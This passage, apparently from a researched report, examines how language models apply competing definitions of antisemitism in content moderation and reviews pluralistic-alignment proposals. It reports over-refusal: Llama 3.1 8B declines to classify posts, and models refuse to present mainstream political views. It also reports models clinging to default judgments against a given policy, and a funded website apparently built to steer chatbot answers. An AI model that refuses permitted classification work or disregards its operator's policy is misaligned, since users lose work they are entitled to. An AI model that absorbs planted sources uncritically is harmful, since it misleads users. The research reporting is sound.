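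Llama 3.1 70B achieved the best overall F1, 0.66, using the five-step prompt, with each tweet run 30 times and the majority answer taken. With the definition and examples but without the five steps, it scored 0.09 lower. A filter that flagged every tweet would score 0.29. On an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, the same model scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 that other researchers had reported for a GPT-3.5 model trained specifically to detect antisemitism. About a third of the tweets it flagged in that version were ones the annotators had not labelled antisemitic.

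The five-step prompt improved the models' scores mainly by making them read the posts more carefully, which would help under any definition, rather than by making them follow the IHRA definition. The steps told the model to break the post down, look for things like sarcasm and quotation, ask whether the author was promoting antisemitism or warning about it, check the post against the IHRA text, and judge the author's stance towards Jews. When the researchers removed one step at a time, the steps on sarcasm, warning and stance mattered most. Removing the IHRA check may have slightly improved the scores of most models.

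The errors support the same conclusion, since two of them look like word association. All eight models flagged a tweet that began "Weapons made in Israel are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing", although the annotators had judged it not antisemitic under the IHRA definition. In this case the models were stricter than the definition, which critics call too broad. They also flagged a baseball fan's tweet about a souvenir of the player Kiké Hernández, because his first name resembles a slur.

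Some of the apparent failures have other explanations. The annotators could open images, links and replies, while the models were given only the text of the tweet. Llama 3.1 8B often refused to answer because it treated a request to classify antisemitism as a request to write it. The smaller Gemma model gave no valid answer about 15 per cent of the time, often because it replied with something like "Ambiguous". The study had to exclude such replies from most comparisons, but "ambiguous" may be the best answer for a tweet that depends on missing context.

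Patel and colleagues tested only the IHRA definition, so their results can't show whether a model would follow a different one. A model that ignored the definition it was given and always applied the IHRA text from memory would do very well on this test. But if a platform gave it the Jerusalem Declaration, it would still flag the sentence that calls Israel's existence a racist endeavor. To find out whether a model follows the definition it is given, researchers need to test it with at least two conflicting definitions and check whether its answers change where the definitions differ.

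### When the written rule conflicts with the habit

Casanova and colleagues tested nine models on five datasets that define toxic speech differently, from insults in online games to hate speech on Twitter. They gave each model 1,000 posts from each dataset, sometimes with only the name of the task, sometimes with the dataset's own definition, and sometimes with a definition from another dataset.

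Giving the models the right definition raised their average accuracy only from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent. Across all the prompts that added definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8 per cent of the mistakes they had made without them. They corrected about half of their errors when they had put their confidence at 60 to 70 per cent, but only a fifth when they had put it above 90 per cent. After three rounds of asking, ending with an explicit request to reconsider, they had corrected only 18.7 per cent of their errors. Some answers counted as errors may be right, because the datasets' annotators may have made mistakes. No prompt should change those answers, so the models probably follow instructions somewhat better than these figures show.

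The borrowed definitions did affect the models' labels. One narrow definition of hate speech changed 23.1 per cent of the labels and made the models under-flag posts by 12 percentage points, while a broad definition of toxicity in games made them over-flag by 13 points. But their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent whichever definition they were given. If an engineer pasted in the IHRA text after the platform had switched to the Jerusalem Declaration, nobody could detect the mistake from the model's confidence scores.

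A model given a narrow definition might simply become more lenient, and its total number of flags could fall as if it had applied the definition. On antisemitism, this can be tested with posts whose labels should change in opposite directions. A model that switches from the IHRA definition to the Jerusalem Declaration should stop flagging the sentence that calls Israel a racist endeavor. It should start flagging a student society that makes Jewish applicants condemn Israel before they can join, which the declaration lists and the IHRA examples do not. It should flag "Jews control the banks" under both. A model that had only become more lenient would still fail to flag the student society.

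Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tried to measure how often a platform's policy overrides a model's own leaning. They first asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whether to remove or allow 500 posts, without giving them a policy. Under a permissive policy, which called for removing only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, Llama reversed 50.9 per cent of its original removals and Mistral 73.4 per cent. Under a strict policy that banned anything offensive, Llama reversed 48.0 per cent of its original decisions to allow a post and Mistral 58.1 per cent.

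The researchers call the remaining cases "alignment inertia", meaning that the model's earlier training resisted the instruction. But their measure counts every unchanged decision as resistance, including decisions that the new policy would also support. The results for the permissive policy look different once one separates the kinds of post:

| Dataset's label for the post | What the study's labels say the permissive policy requires | Llama changed to "allow" | Mistral changed to "allow" |
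|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Remove | 23.3% | 55.0% |
| Offensive | Allow | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Neither | Allow | 74.5% | 88.5% |

Llama kept removing most of the hate speech, which was correct by the study's own labels. Its clearest failures were on the other posts, where it still removed a third of the offensive ones and a quarter of the harmless ones despite an instruction not to remove posts for being rude. Mistral obeyed more often on those posts but also allowed over half of the hate speech. Similarly, under the strict policy, most of the supposed resistance came from posts labeled harmless, which should stay up.

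The same problem affects the study's most surprising claim, that fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired policy) can make a model less likely to follow instructions. After fine-tuning on the strict policy, the share of decisions that changed fell from 48.0 to 21.3 per cent for Llama and from 58.1 to 11.6 per cent for Mistral. But most of the posts in that comparison were neither hateful nor offensive, and the training examples marked such posts as ones to allow, so the models may just have learned to allow them. The baseline is also in doubt, because the baseline prompt that the study prints for both of its topics asks the model to review a "health claim".

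The wording of a definition also affects how well a model classifies hate speech, and the effect varies by model. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as the target, the list of protected traits and the exceptions. They recombined most of these elements into new definitions and tested them on three small models and three datasets. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences, adding HateCheck's own definition lowered Llama 3's score from 84.8 to 76.7 and Mistral's from 78.6 to 75.1, but raised Flan-T5's from 72.2 to 76.0. Scores are F1 averaged over hateful and harmless posts, out of 100. Llama 3 may have seen HateCheck in training, which would have inflated the score it got without a definition. Mistral's best score, 81.7, came with a longer definition that listed protected traits, described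 possible consequences and mentioned coded language.

Single clauses in a definition had fairly specific effects. When the definition of hate speech explicitly excluded attacks on someone's ideas or personality, Mistral's error rate on harmless posts that look hateful fell from 34.8 to 23.3 per cent, but the model missed more hate speech written in disguised spelling. The Jerusalem Declaration's five guidelines on what is not antisemitic are exclusions of this kind. Adding them to a prompt would probably reduce false alarms about boycotts, but a platform that did so should check whether the model also misses more coded attacks on Jews.

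All three studies mostly tested models that were small or already old by late 2026. Newer models generally handle long instructions better, so failure rates today are probably lower. None tested rival definitions of antisemitism, a topic on which the training text is likely to be more one-sided than it is on toxicity.

### Classifiers that read the rule each time

Instead of relying on a general chatbot, some developers build policy-conditioned classifiers, which receive a policy and a post together and decide only whether the post breaks the policy. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing the question "Is this hate speech?" with "Does this violate the hate speech policy?" People in both camps can check the answer to the second question, even if they dislike the policy.

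The difficulty is in training. If every policy in the training data bans racial slurs, a model can learn to flag slurs and never read the policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, prevent this by training on policies that contradict one another. They proceed roughly as follows:

1. They write a moderate policy on a subject such as hate speech.
2. They write four more, ranging from very permissive to very strict.
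3. For some subjects they make three to five small variations on each of these, for example by taking one group off the protected list.
4. They label the same posts under every policy, so that one post may break some policies and comply with others.
5. They train the model on triplets of policy, post and label.

A model that relies on a general sense of what is hateful will fail on this data, because the correct label for the same post changes with the policy. CoPE, the model trained on this data, has 9 billion parameters and outputs a single 0 or 1 in under a fifth of a second. On hate speech policies and posts absent from its training data, it scored an F1 of 0.91, against 0.87 for GPT-4o, a far larger general model from OpenAI. On an outside dataset, both scored 0.84.

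The method only works if each policy gives clear answers, and Chakrabarti and colleagues required an agreement of 0.9. To reach it, they asked a language model to reword the policy, had a labelling tool based on GPT-4 apply both versions, and reviewed by hand the posts that received different labels. They then clarified the policy and repeated the process. This finds wording that the tool applies inconsistently, but it is less good at finding tendencies that affect the tool's labels under both versions. For example, if the tool treated every attack on Zionism as an attack on Jews under both wordings, the labels would match and the researchers would not review those posts.

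They also left out any criterion that requires inferring an author's intentions or checking whether a claim is true. This is a serious limit when classifying antisemitism, because parts of the Nexus Document and the Jerusalem Declaration depend on the speaker's reasons. Users can still give CoPE either text as a policy, but CoPE was not trained to apply those parts.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy along with the post. Chakrabarti and colleagues list it as an open model that writes out several steps of reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas CoPE gives only the verdict. Writing the reasoning takes time, which matters to a platform with millions of posts a day. But a moderator can read the reasoning and might find that the model applied the IHRA example on self-determination to a post that only called for a boycott. The moderator could then add a line about boycotts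 to the policy.

The Contextual Policy Engine, which Willats and colleagues built at the company Contextual AI, retrieves the relevant passages of a long policy and then judges a post against them. They tested it by editing the policy's list of protected groups. When they added Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters), the system scored an F1 of 0.97 on posts about those groups. When they then removed one of these groups, it correctly allowed at least 97 per cent of posts about that group, most of them attacks it had flagged before. A model that relied on its default definition would probably have kept flagging dehumanising attacks on homeless people, so this is good evidence that the system follows its policy.

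But the edits had side effects. Taking homeless people off the list reduced the system's detection rate for attacks on Trump voters from 94 to 85 per cent, although the rule about Trump voters hadn't changed. The test was also easy, since the posts came from templates and each edit only added or deleted a name. Switching definitions of antisemitism changes what counts as an attack on a group that stays protected, which is harder to determine from a list.

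### Precedents in place of a rule

If models don't apply definitions reliably, a platform could instead decide each post by comparing it with earlier cases, as judges do with precedents. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built such a system, CaseLaw, for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. One model summarises each post while preserving its most suspicious phrases, and another turns the summary into a list of numbers used to measure how similar two posts are. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of about 40,000 that moderators have already labelled. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote for its label if the new post meets that threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case is similar enough.

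The platform changes the policy by relabelling cases in CaseLaw's library, without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested this on posts that stir up hostility between men and women, using a policy revision that changed the labels of a fifth of the 50,000 posts in their dataset. CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 per cent and its recall from 83.9 to 82.8, while a model fine-tuned on the subject fell from about 77 per cent on both measures to about 65. Much of CaseLaw's advantage comes from the relabelled library, which contained the new policy's labels for thousands of similar posts. Somebody had to supply those labels, and a library of 40,000 posts would have needed about 8,000 new ones if the changes were spread evenly.

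Precedents are attractive for a contested category because a user whose post is removed could see the earlier cases that led to the decision and argue that hers is different. The system also gives the same post the same result every time. By comparison, when Lu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol, a recent general model, write the summaries five times, the five most similar cases changed for 8 to 12 per cent of posts.

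But similarity is a poor substitute for a reason when a small difference in wording matters a lot. "One state from the river to the sea with equal rights for all" and "One state from the river to the sea with no Jews in it" share most of their words, but the Jerusalem Declaration protects the first and condemns the second. CaseLaw stores the reasons for past decisions, but only their labels count in the vote. Lu and colleagues also warn that a label can win votes just because too many cases in the library carry it. Whoever chooses the precedents therefore has considerable power over where the boundary falls, even without writing a definition.

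### Rules that leave out the disputed word

A written policy can avoid the argument over what "antisemitic" means by describing the posts it bans. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a ban on "offensive content about protected groups", which a model can apply from its own associations, with a policy that bans calls for violence against members of listed groups and defines violence. A platform could ban posts that say Jews secretly control governments, banks or the media, and posts that call for harm to Jews. A moderator can apply these rules without deciding whether the author is an antisemite, and the author can see which words broke them.

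Meta's rule on the word "Zionists" is the best-known attempt at something like this. In July 2024 the company announced that it would remove attacks on "Zionists" when the word meant Jews or Israelis rather than supporters of a political movement. The signs it listed included claims that Zionists run the world or control the media, comparisons with animals or filth, and calls for physical harm. Meta still allowed criticism of Zionism as a political movement. In January 2025 it replaced its hate speech policy with a looser one on "hateful conduct", so a developer who wants to copy the rule should use the current policy rather than the 2024 announcement.

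The rule handles clear cases well. It prohibits "Zionists are vermin who control the media" but allows "Zionism is a mistaken form of nationalism." People who prefer different definitions of antisemitism could agree on both results, since the first post is antisemitic under any of those definitions and the second is at most disputed.

Moderators still have to judge the cases in between. "Zionists control the Knesset" is an ordinary statement about which parties win Israeli elections. "Zionists control Congress" could be the old myth in new words or an exaggerated complaint about lobbying, and a moderator would need to see the person's other posts to tell which. Someone may also quote the myth to mock it. A classifier that looks for "Zionists" near "control" will flag all of these, much as the models in Patel's study flagged a baseball player's name.

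Writing a rule in terms of observable features also doesn't settle which features to ban. A platform could write, "Remove posts that say Jews have no right to a state." The rule never uses the word "antisemitic", and two moderators would probably apply it the same way. But a platform that includes it sides with the IHRA definition on the most disputed example, and one that leaves it out takes the other side. Such wording lets people see the choice and argue about it directly, whoever has the authority to make it.

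### Websites written for chatbots to cite

A platform controls the policy in its prompt, but not the pages a chatbot reads when it searches the web. In August 2026 reporters found a site that seemed to have been designed for chatbots to read. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank, and most of its report titles are questions. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes an investigation by The Guardian, which counted 124 reports between 6 and 14 August, totaling more than 560,000 words. The newspaper found no evidence that the institute existed as a legal entity anywhere.

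The United States requires people who try to influence Americans for a foreign government to register, so the money is on the public record. According to filings reviewed by The Jerusalem Post, Piro Inc., a New York media company, registered to work for Havas Media Germany on behalf of LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. An agreement dated 30 April 2026 set aside $900,000 for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", and a July work order added $100,000 for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. The filings don't show that Israel paid the whole sum or that all of it was for Hanover. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* reports that Piro received the $900,000, but the contracts alone don't prove that.

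The evidence that the site was meant for chatbots is strong. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that the site has an llms.txt file, which makes it easier for language models to read. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg has advertised the company's study of how chatbots build their answers. The two outlets also ran reports through detection software, which flagged every one as AI-written. Such software makes mistakes, but a site that published 73 reports in two days almost certainly had help from AI.

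There is less evidence that it worked. Politico reported that ChatGPT cited Hanover in answer to neutral questions. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, relied heavily on the site when asked "Is the IDF the most moral army?" Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok used no sources. Hanover has a report with almost the same title as the Post's question, so it is not surprising that a search engine found it. Nobody has published figures on how often Hanover turns up for the varied questions ordinary users ask.

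A citation also doesn't show that the cited site changed the answer. To test that, researchers would need to ask a chatbot the same questions with the site in its search results and with it blocked, then compare the answers. These tests don't show that any company has trained a model on Hanover's reports, either. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists ChatGPT and Perplexity as "alleged" to be implicated. Its entry is based on news coverage and includes no new test.

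The reports are subtler than "propaganda" suggests. The Hanover Institute's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) concludes that research has not settled the question. It calls the IHRA definition contested and admits that a different framework could draw the line elsewhere. But it takes its figures on online speech from studies that used the IHRA definition, including the finding that 13.1 per cent of a sample of conversations about Israel were antisemitic. A chatbot that repeated this figure without saying that it depends on the IHRA definition would present one side's view of the disputed cases as a measurement. According to Wullman, a single 2022 study of Facebook comments, which also used a scheme based on the IHRA definition, appears 454 times across 88 of the institute's reports. Repetition on this scale could reinforce a model's default definition even if every sentence were accurate.

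The Hanover Institute's *What Is Zionism?* (2026) says that researchers measure Zionism as support for a Jewish state, using anti-Israel attitudes and denial of Jewish self-determination as the closest substitute. This would be a strange default definition for a chatbot, since many Zionists have a low opinion of Israel's government.

Rosenberg told Politico that Piro was publishing accurate, sourced information to answer false claims about Israel. The site discloses that it is government-funded and does not call itself independent or neutral. It defends not naming its authors by arguing that readers should judge the sources and that the subject attracts harassment. Responsible Statecraft, though very critical, notes that some reports contradict the Israeli government, including one that finds weak evidence for blaming antisemitism at universities on foreign funding. The disclosure is a fair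 answer to the charge of secrecy for readers of the site, but it doesn't help someone who reads only a chatbot's answer, unless the answer includes it.

Israel had made similar efforts before Hanover. The Forward reported on a contract worth $1.5 million a month with Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, that included plans to shape what GPT-based chatbots say. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* quotes the firm's contract with Havas as promising websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". According to Responsible Statecraft, an investigation by the news site Drop Site found that several chatbots cited Parscale's websites without mentioning who paid for them. Responsible Statecraft also says that Copilot and Gemini had been "trained" on the sites, but an outsider can seldom tell from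 an answer whether a model learned something in training or just looked it up.

Other governments do this too. The best-documented case is Russia's. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites about a third of the time. Gizmodo points out that companies use the same techniques to promote their products. Israel's campaign is unusually visible partly because its contractors registered as foreign agents. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, used their filings to estimate that Israel has spent over $100 million on influence in the United States since 2023. An American group with no foreign government behind it could publish hundreds of reports built around the Jerusalem Declaration or the IHRA definition without having to file anything.

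## Proposals for pluralistic alignment

A company may not want to choose one definition of antisemitism for everyone who uses its model. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values rather than one averaged set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to do this, and much of the later research tests one of them.

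### Three kinds of pluralism

Let *M* be a model and *x* a question.

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable answers to *x*, then *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*). The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerable model takes the view that the user asks it to take. Given a perspective *a*, the answer *M*(*x*, *a*) follows from *a*.
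- A distributional model gives each answer as often as the members of some population *G* do. For every answer *y*, P_M(*y* | *x*) ≈ P_G(*y* | *x*).

Suppose someone asks whether it is antisemitic to say, "The existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor." An Overton-pluralistic model might answer: "The IHRA definition lists this as an example of antisemitism because it denies Jews self-determination. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, opposing a Jewish state isn't antisemitic in itself. Under the Nexus Document, the answer depends on the speaker's reason."

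A steerable model would answer "Not on its face" if the user asked for the Jerusalem Declaration and "Yes, unless the context shows otherwise" for the IHRA definition. A distributional model matched to the hundred annotators in the earlier example, 55 of whom called the sentence antisemitic, would answer "Yes" in about 55 of 100 conversations and "No" in the rest.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

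Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second condition would let in popular falsehoods, such as the myth that Jews control the banks in a country where a third of adults believed it. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and allow developers to add restrictions such as safety rules, but then the developer decides what is reasonable.

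A developer could start from the three published definitions of antisemitism, which come with reasons that anyone can examine, but would still have to explain why a fourth doesn't belong with them. A moderation filter can't use this kind of pluralism because it has to either keep or remove each post.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many views models cover. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, voted on other people's answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented their own view. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike. A reply counted as covering a group's view if the group rated it at least 4 on average, and a model's score was the average share of groups it covered.

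The models, now well over a year old, scored between 0.35 and 0.42 out of 1. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score only to 0.69. But the scoring is harsh, because the voting produced 17 groups on defunding the police and 16 on free speech. Few people would want to read a reply that covered 17 positions, though three definitions are much easier to cover.

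The same study found that models covering more views tended to be those that people in another study had rated as more politically slanted. The correlation was moderate (magnitude 0.41) and based on seven models, so it could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a company that trains its model to seem neutral may be teaching it to leave views out.

Adding more views doesn't always improve an answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes coverage, the share of people's actual views that an answer includes, from validity, the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. For example, the actual views on the racist-endeavor sentence might be those of the IHRA definition, the Jerusalem Declaration and Nexus. A reply that gave only the first two, and added two that nobody holds, would then have a coverage of 2/3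 and a validity of 2/4.

Training can make a model cover more views without ensuring that anyone holds them. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a small model for matching a list of reference views and for not repeating itself. Its average coverage score rose to 46.7, compared with 27.2 when they asked the untrained model for several perspectives. But the reward doesn't penalise views that nobody holds. The researchers also had a language model add perspectives to the reference lists so that every situation had at least five. A model trained this way might well invent positions on a question that has only two or three serious ones. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models already tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a debate contains.

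### What stops a user from steering toward hatred

The definition of steerability doesn't limit which perspective *a* can be. A user could write, "Hostility to Jews is antisemitic only when they have done nothing to deserve it," and then ask whether the myth that Jews control the banks is antisemitic. A perfectly steerable model would help the user excuse the myth. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may need to rule out some perspectives, such as hateful ones, and that the choice will be subjective.

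A chatbot can report what follows from a definition without adopting it. It could reply that the user's definition would not count the myth as antisemitic, that every serious definition does, and that the myth is false. A filter can't add such a comment, so if an operator puts the hateful definition into its prompt and the filter follows it, the posts stay up. The company that supplies the filter therefore has to decide which definitions its customers may use.

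In practice, many models are hard to steer even toward ordinary views. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to make four small models answer American survey questions as 13 groups would, including Democrats, Republicans and people on low incomes. They used three methods: a one-line description of the group in the prompt, further training on the group's preferred answers, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then looked at held-out questions on which the groups' most common answers differed.

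| Method | Model picked its own group's most common answer | Model picked another group's |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line description | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on preferred answers | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on pairs | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Prompting with a one-line description hardly changed anything. Training on pairs worked best, but the models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and that gap roughly doubled after training even though both groups had the same amount of training data. The comparison is unfair to prompting because the trained models learned from thousands of examples, while the prompted ones got a single line. A platform that puts a whole definition in the prompt gives the model much more information.

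Steering can also change a model's answers in the wrong direction. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a response to steering shows only that the answers changed, and that researchers have to compare the new answers with evidence about the people concerned. A model told to answer "as a British Jew" might start giving enthusiastically Zionist answers, although the 2015 survey found that many British Jews don't call themselves Zionists. Steering a model with a written definition instead avoids this stereotype, and anyone can check the answer against the definition's text.

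*POW* (2025), a study of political "Overton windows", found that most of the models it tested would not or could not present authoritarian views, left or right, or views that combine free markets with social liberalism. Refusing to present views of the last kind is hard to defend on safety grounds, because mainstream parties in many countries hold them. A model that explained only one camp's position on Zionism would have the same fault.

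### Why matching a population can't give a ruling

A moderator who asks the distributional model about the racist-endeavor sentence will get "Yes" 55 per cent of the time. Two users who post the sentence have a 49.5 per cent chance (2 × 0.55 × 0.45) of receiving different rulings. A user whose post is removed can post it again, and will need about two attempts on average to get it through. Nobody could explain to that user why someone else's identical post is still up, because the only difference was chance.

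Sorensen and colleagues say that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They have other uses in mind, such as testing survey questions on simulated respondents. A chatbot could also state the proportion in one consistent answer, such as "About 55 per cent of these annotators called it antisemitic", which would be informative as long as it said who the annotators were.

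Companies' usual training seems to make models worse at matching how a population's answers are distributed. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers before and after such training with survey answers from several countries, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that the instruction-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than the originals in all ten comparisons. It proposed a training method that had the best calibration in nine of 15 comparisons.

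*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of the same change. On open-ended questions, much of the variety that training removes is irrelevant or unhelpful text, and the trained model combines in one long answer what the original model would have spread over several. This is better for somebody asking a chatbot about a disputed sentence, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how many people hold each view.

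A model can also match the overall percentage while being seriously wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose an answer. A model that swapped the two groups would still predict the correct total of 50 per cent. Similarly, a model could be right about how many people in a country call boycotts of Israel antisemitic but wrong about whether Jewish or non-Jewish people are more likely to do so.

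### What the training data leave out

All three kinds of pluralism depend on data about what different people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that the usual way of collecting such data misses many preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person 20 everyday requests, each with four possible replies. The replies differed in whether they reflected religious and traditional values or secular ones, and in whether they stressed security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But 21 models given the same requests in English almost always gave secular replies that favoured self-expression, which matched only 41 per cent of the human preferences.

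Companies usually ask annotators to choose among replies written by models. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four replies contained even one traditional reply. If all four replies to a question about Zionism relied on the IHRA definition, annotators who preferred the Jerusalem Declaration could not show that preference, and hiring more of them would not help.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied replies from one model with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets that included a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent. Models fine-tuned on the more varied replies beat their original versions at expressing a chosen value in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons, while models fine-tuned on the usual replies stayed close to chance. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so the figures measure how well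 the fine-tuned models learned that model's interpretation of each value.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. A company could collect similar data on antisemitism by making sure each set of replies included one based on each definition.

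Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, asked whether culture affects what people consider unsafe. After screening more than a thousand papers, they found only eight datasets that recorded both where raters came from and traits such as age and gender. In six of the eight, a rater's cultural region helped predict their ratings even after accounting for those traits. The effect was small, explaining on average under 5 per cent of the remaining differences between raters.

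Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups, by how traditional or secular they are and by how much they value security or self-expression. In most of the datasets they could check, about 10 per cent of items would probably be called unsafe by just one group and safe by the others. Under a stricter threshold, the figure was about 3 per cent. They conclude that a company that left out the one group that would call an item unsafe would wrongly label it safe.

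The word "wrongly" assumes that the objecting group is right. In one example, a comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from one group of more traditional countries called it offensive, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive group did. A filter that gave every group a veto would remove criticism of the Church. On antisemitism, it would in effect apply the broadest definition that any group favoured. These groups also would not represent Jews, who are a small minority in every country except Israel.

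Models could not reliably replace the missing raters. On the largest dataset in that test, four models did not consistently predict each group's judgement better than a rule of always answering "unsafe". The models were more useful for finding items on which the groups might disagree, so that people could rate those first.

### Letting the public write the rules

A company could also ask the public to write the rules its model learns from. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with a method that Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The team then multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a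 rule:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The team put the highest-scoring rules into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model to follow it. The lowest score included was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85 per cent support in each group. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and did about equally well on language and mathematics.

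*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because a large group can't pass a rule that a smaller one rejects. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. About one American adult in forty is Jewish, so a sample of this size would include roughly 25 Jews, probably too few for the software to identify as a separate group.

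The formula would also exclude rules on disputed cases. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other supported the rule "Treat denial of Israel's right to exist as antisemitic." The rule would score 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. If everyone else supported the opposite rule, the opposite rule would score 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Neither rule would be included, and the model would fall back on whatever it had learned elsewhere. A rule against Holocaust denial with 95 per cent support in both groups would score 0.90 and pass easily.

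### Deliberation with a model as mediator

Votes record what people think before they have heard the other side. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that lets people revise their views. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who tied legitimate decisions to fair public argument. It works in four steps:

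1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

Participants in Britain preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The questions were mostly about British public policy, which is an easier test than Zionism would be.

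Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used a related method on a much harder subject. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered questions and voted on one another's statements. The organisers ranked each statement mainly by its support in the group that liked it least, so 90 per cent support among Israelis and 30 per cent among Palestinians counted as 30. A language model used the highest-ranked statements to write clearer ones, experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. Every final statement had at least 84 per cent support on each side.

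This shows that people on opposite sides of the conflict can agree on a text during a war, but the wider publics might not, because peacebuilders are unusually willing to seek agreement and the method selects statements they already agree on. Applied to antisemitism, either system might well produce something like "Hatred of Jews is wrong, and people must be free to criticise Israel." Both camps would sign that, but a moderator couldn't use it to decide about the racist-endeavor sentence.

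### Choosing a voting rule

If people still disagree after talking, someone has to combine their judgements, and social choice theory studies the ways of doing it. Imagine three people who score two options for a disputed post from 0 to 10:

| Option | Amira | Ben | Carla | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the post | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Leave it up with a note about the dispute | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

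A rule that maximises the average score deletes the post, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person leaves it up. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula with a parameter that moves it from the first rule to the second. Someone has to choose the parameter's value, and each camp can work out which value suits it. The second rule also lets anyone block an option by scoring it 0.

A stranger problem appears when people vote on reasons as well as verdicts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), and it is known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose a platform counts a post as antisemitic if it is hostile and if the hostility is aimed at Jews as Jews. The three people apply both criteria to the racist-endeavor sentence:

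| Voter | Is it hostile? | Is it aimed at Jews as Jews? | Is it antisemitic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Yes | No, at a state | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | No, it is a claim about history | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

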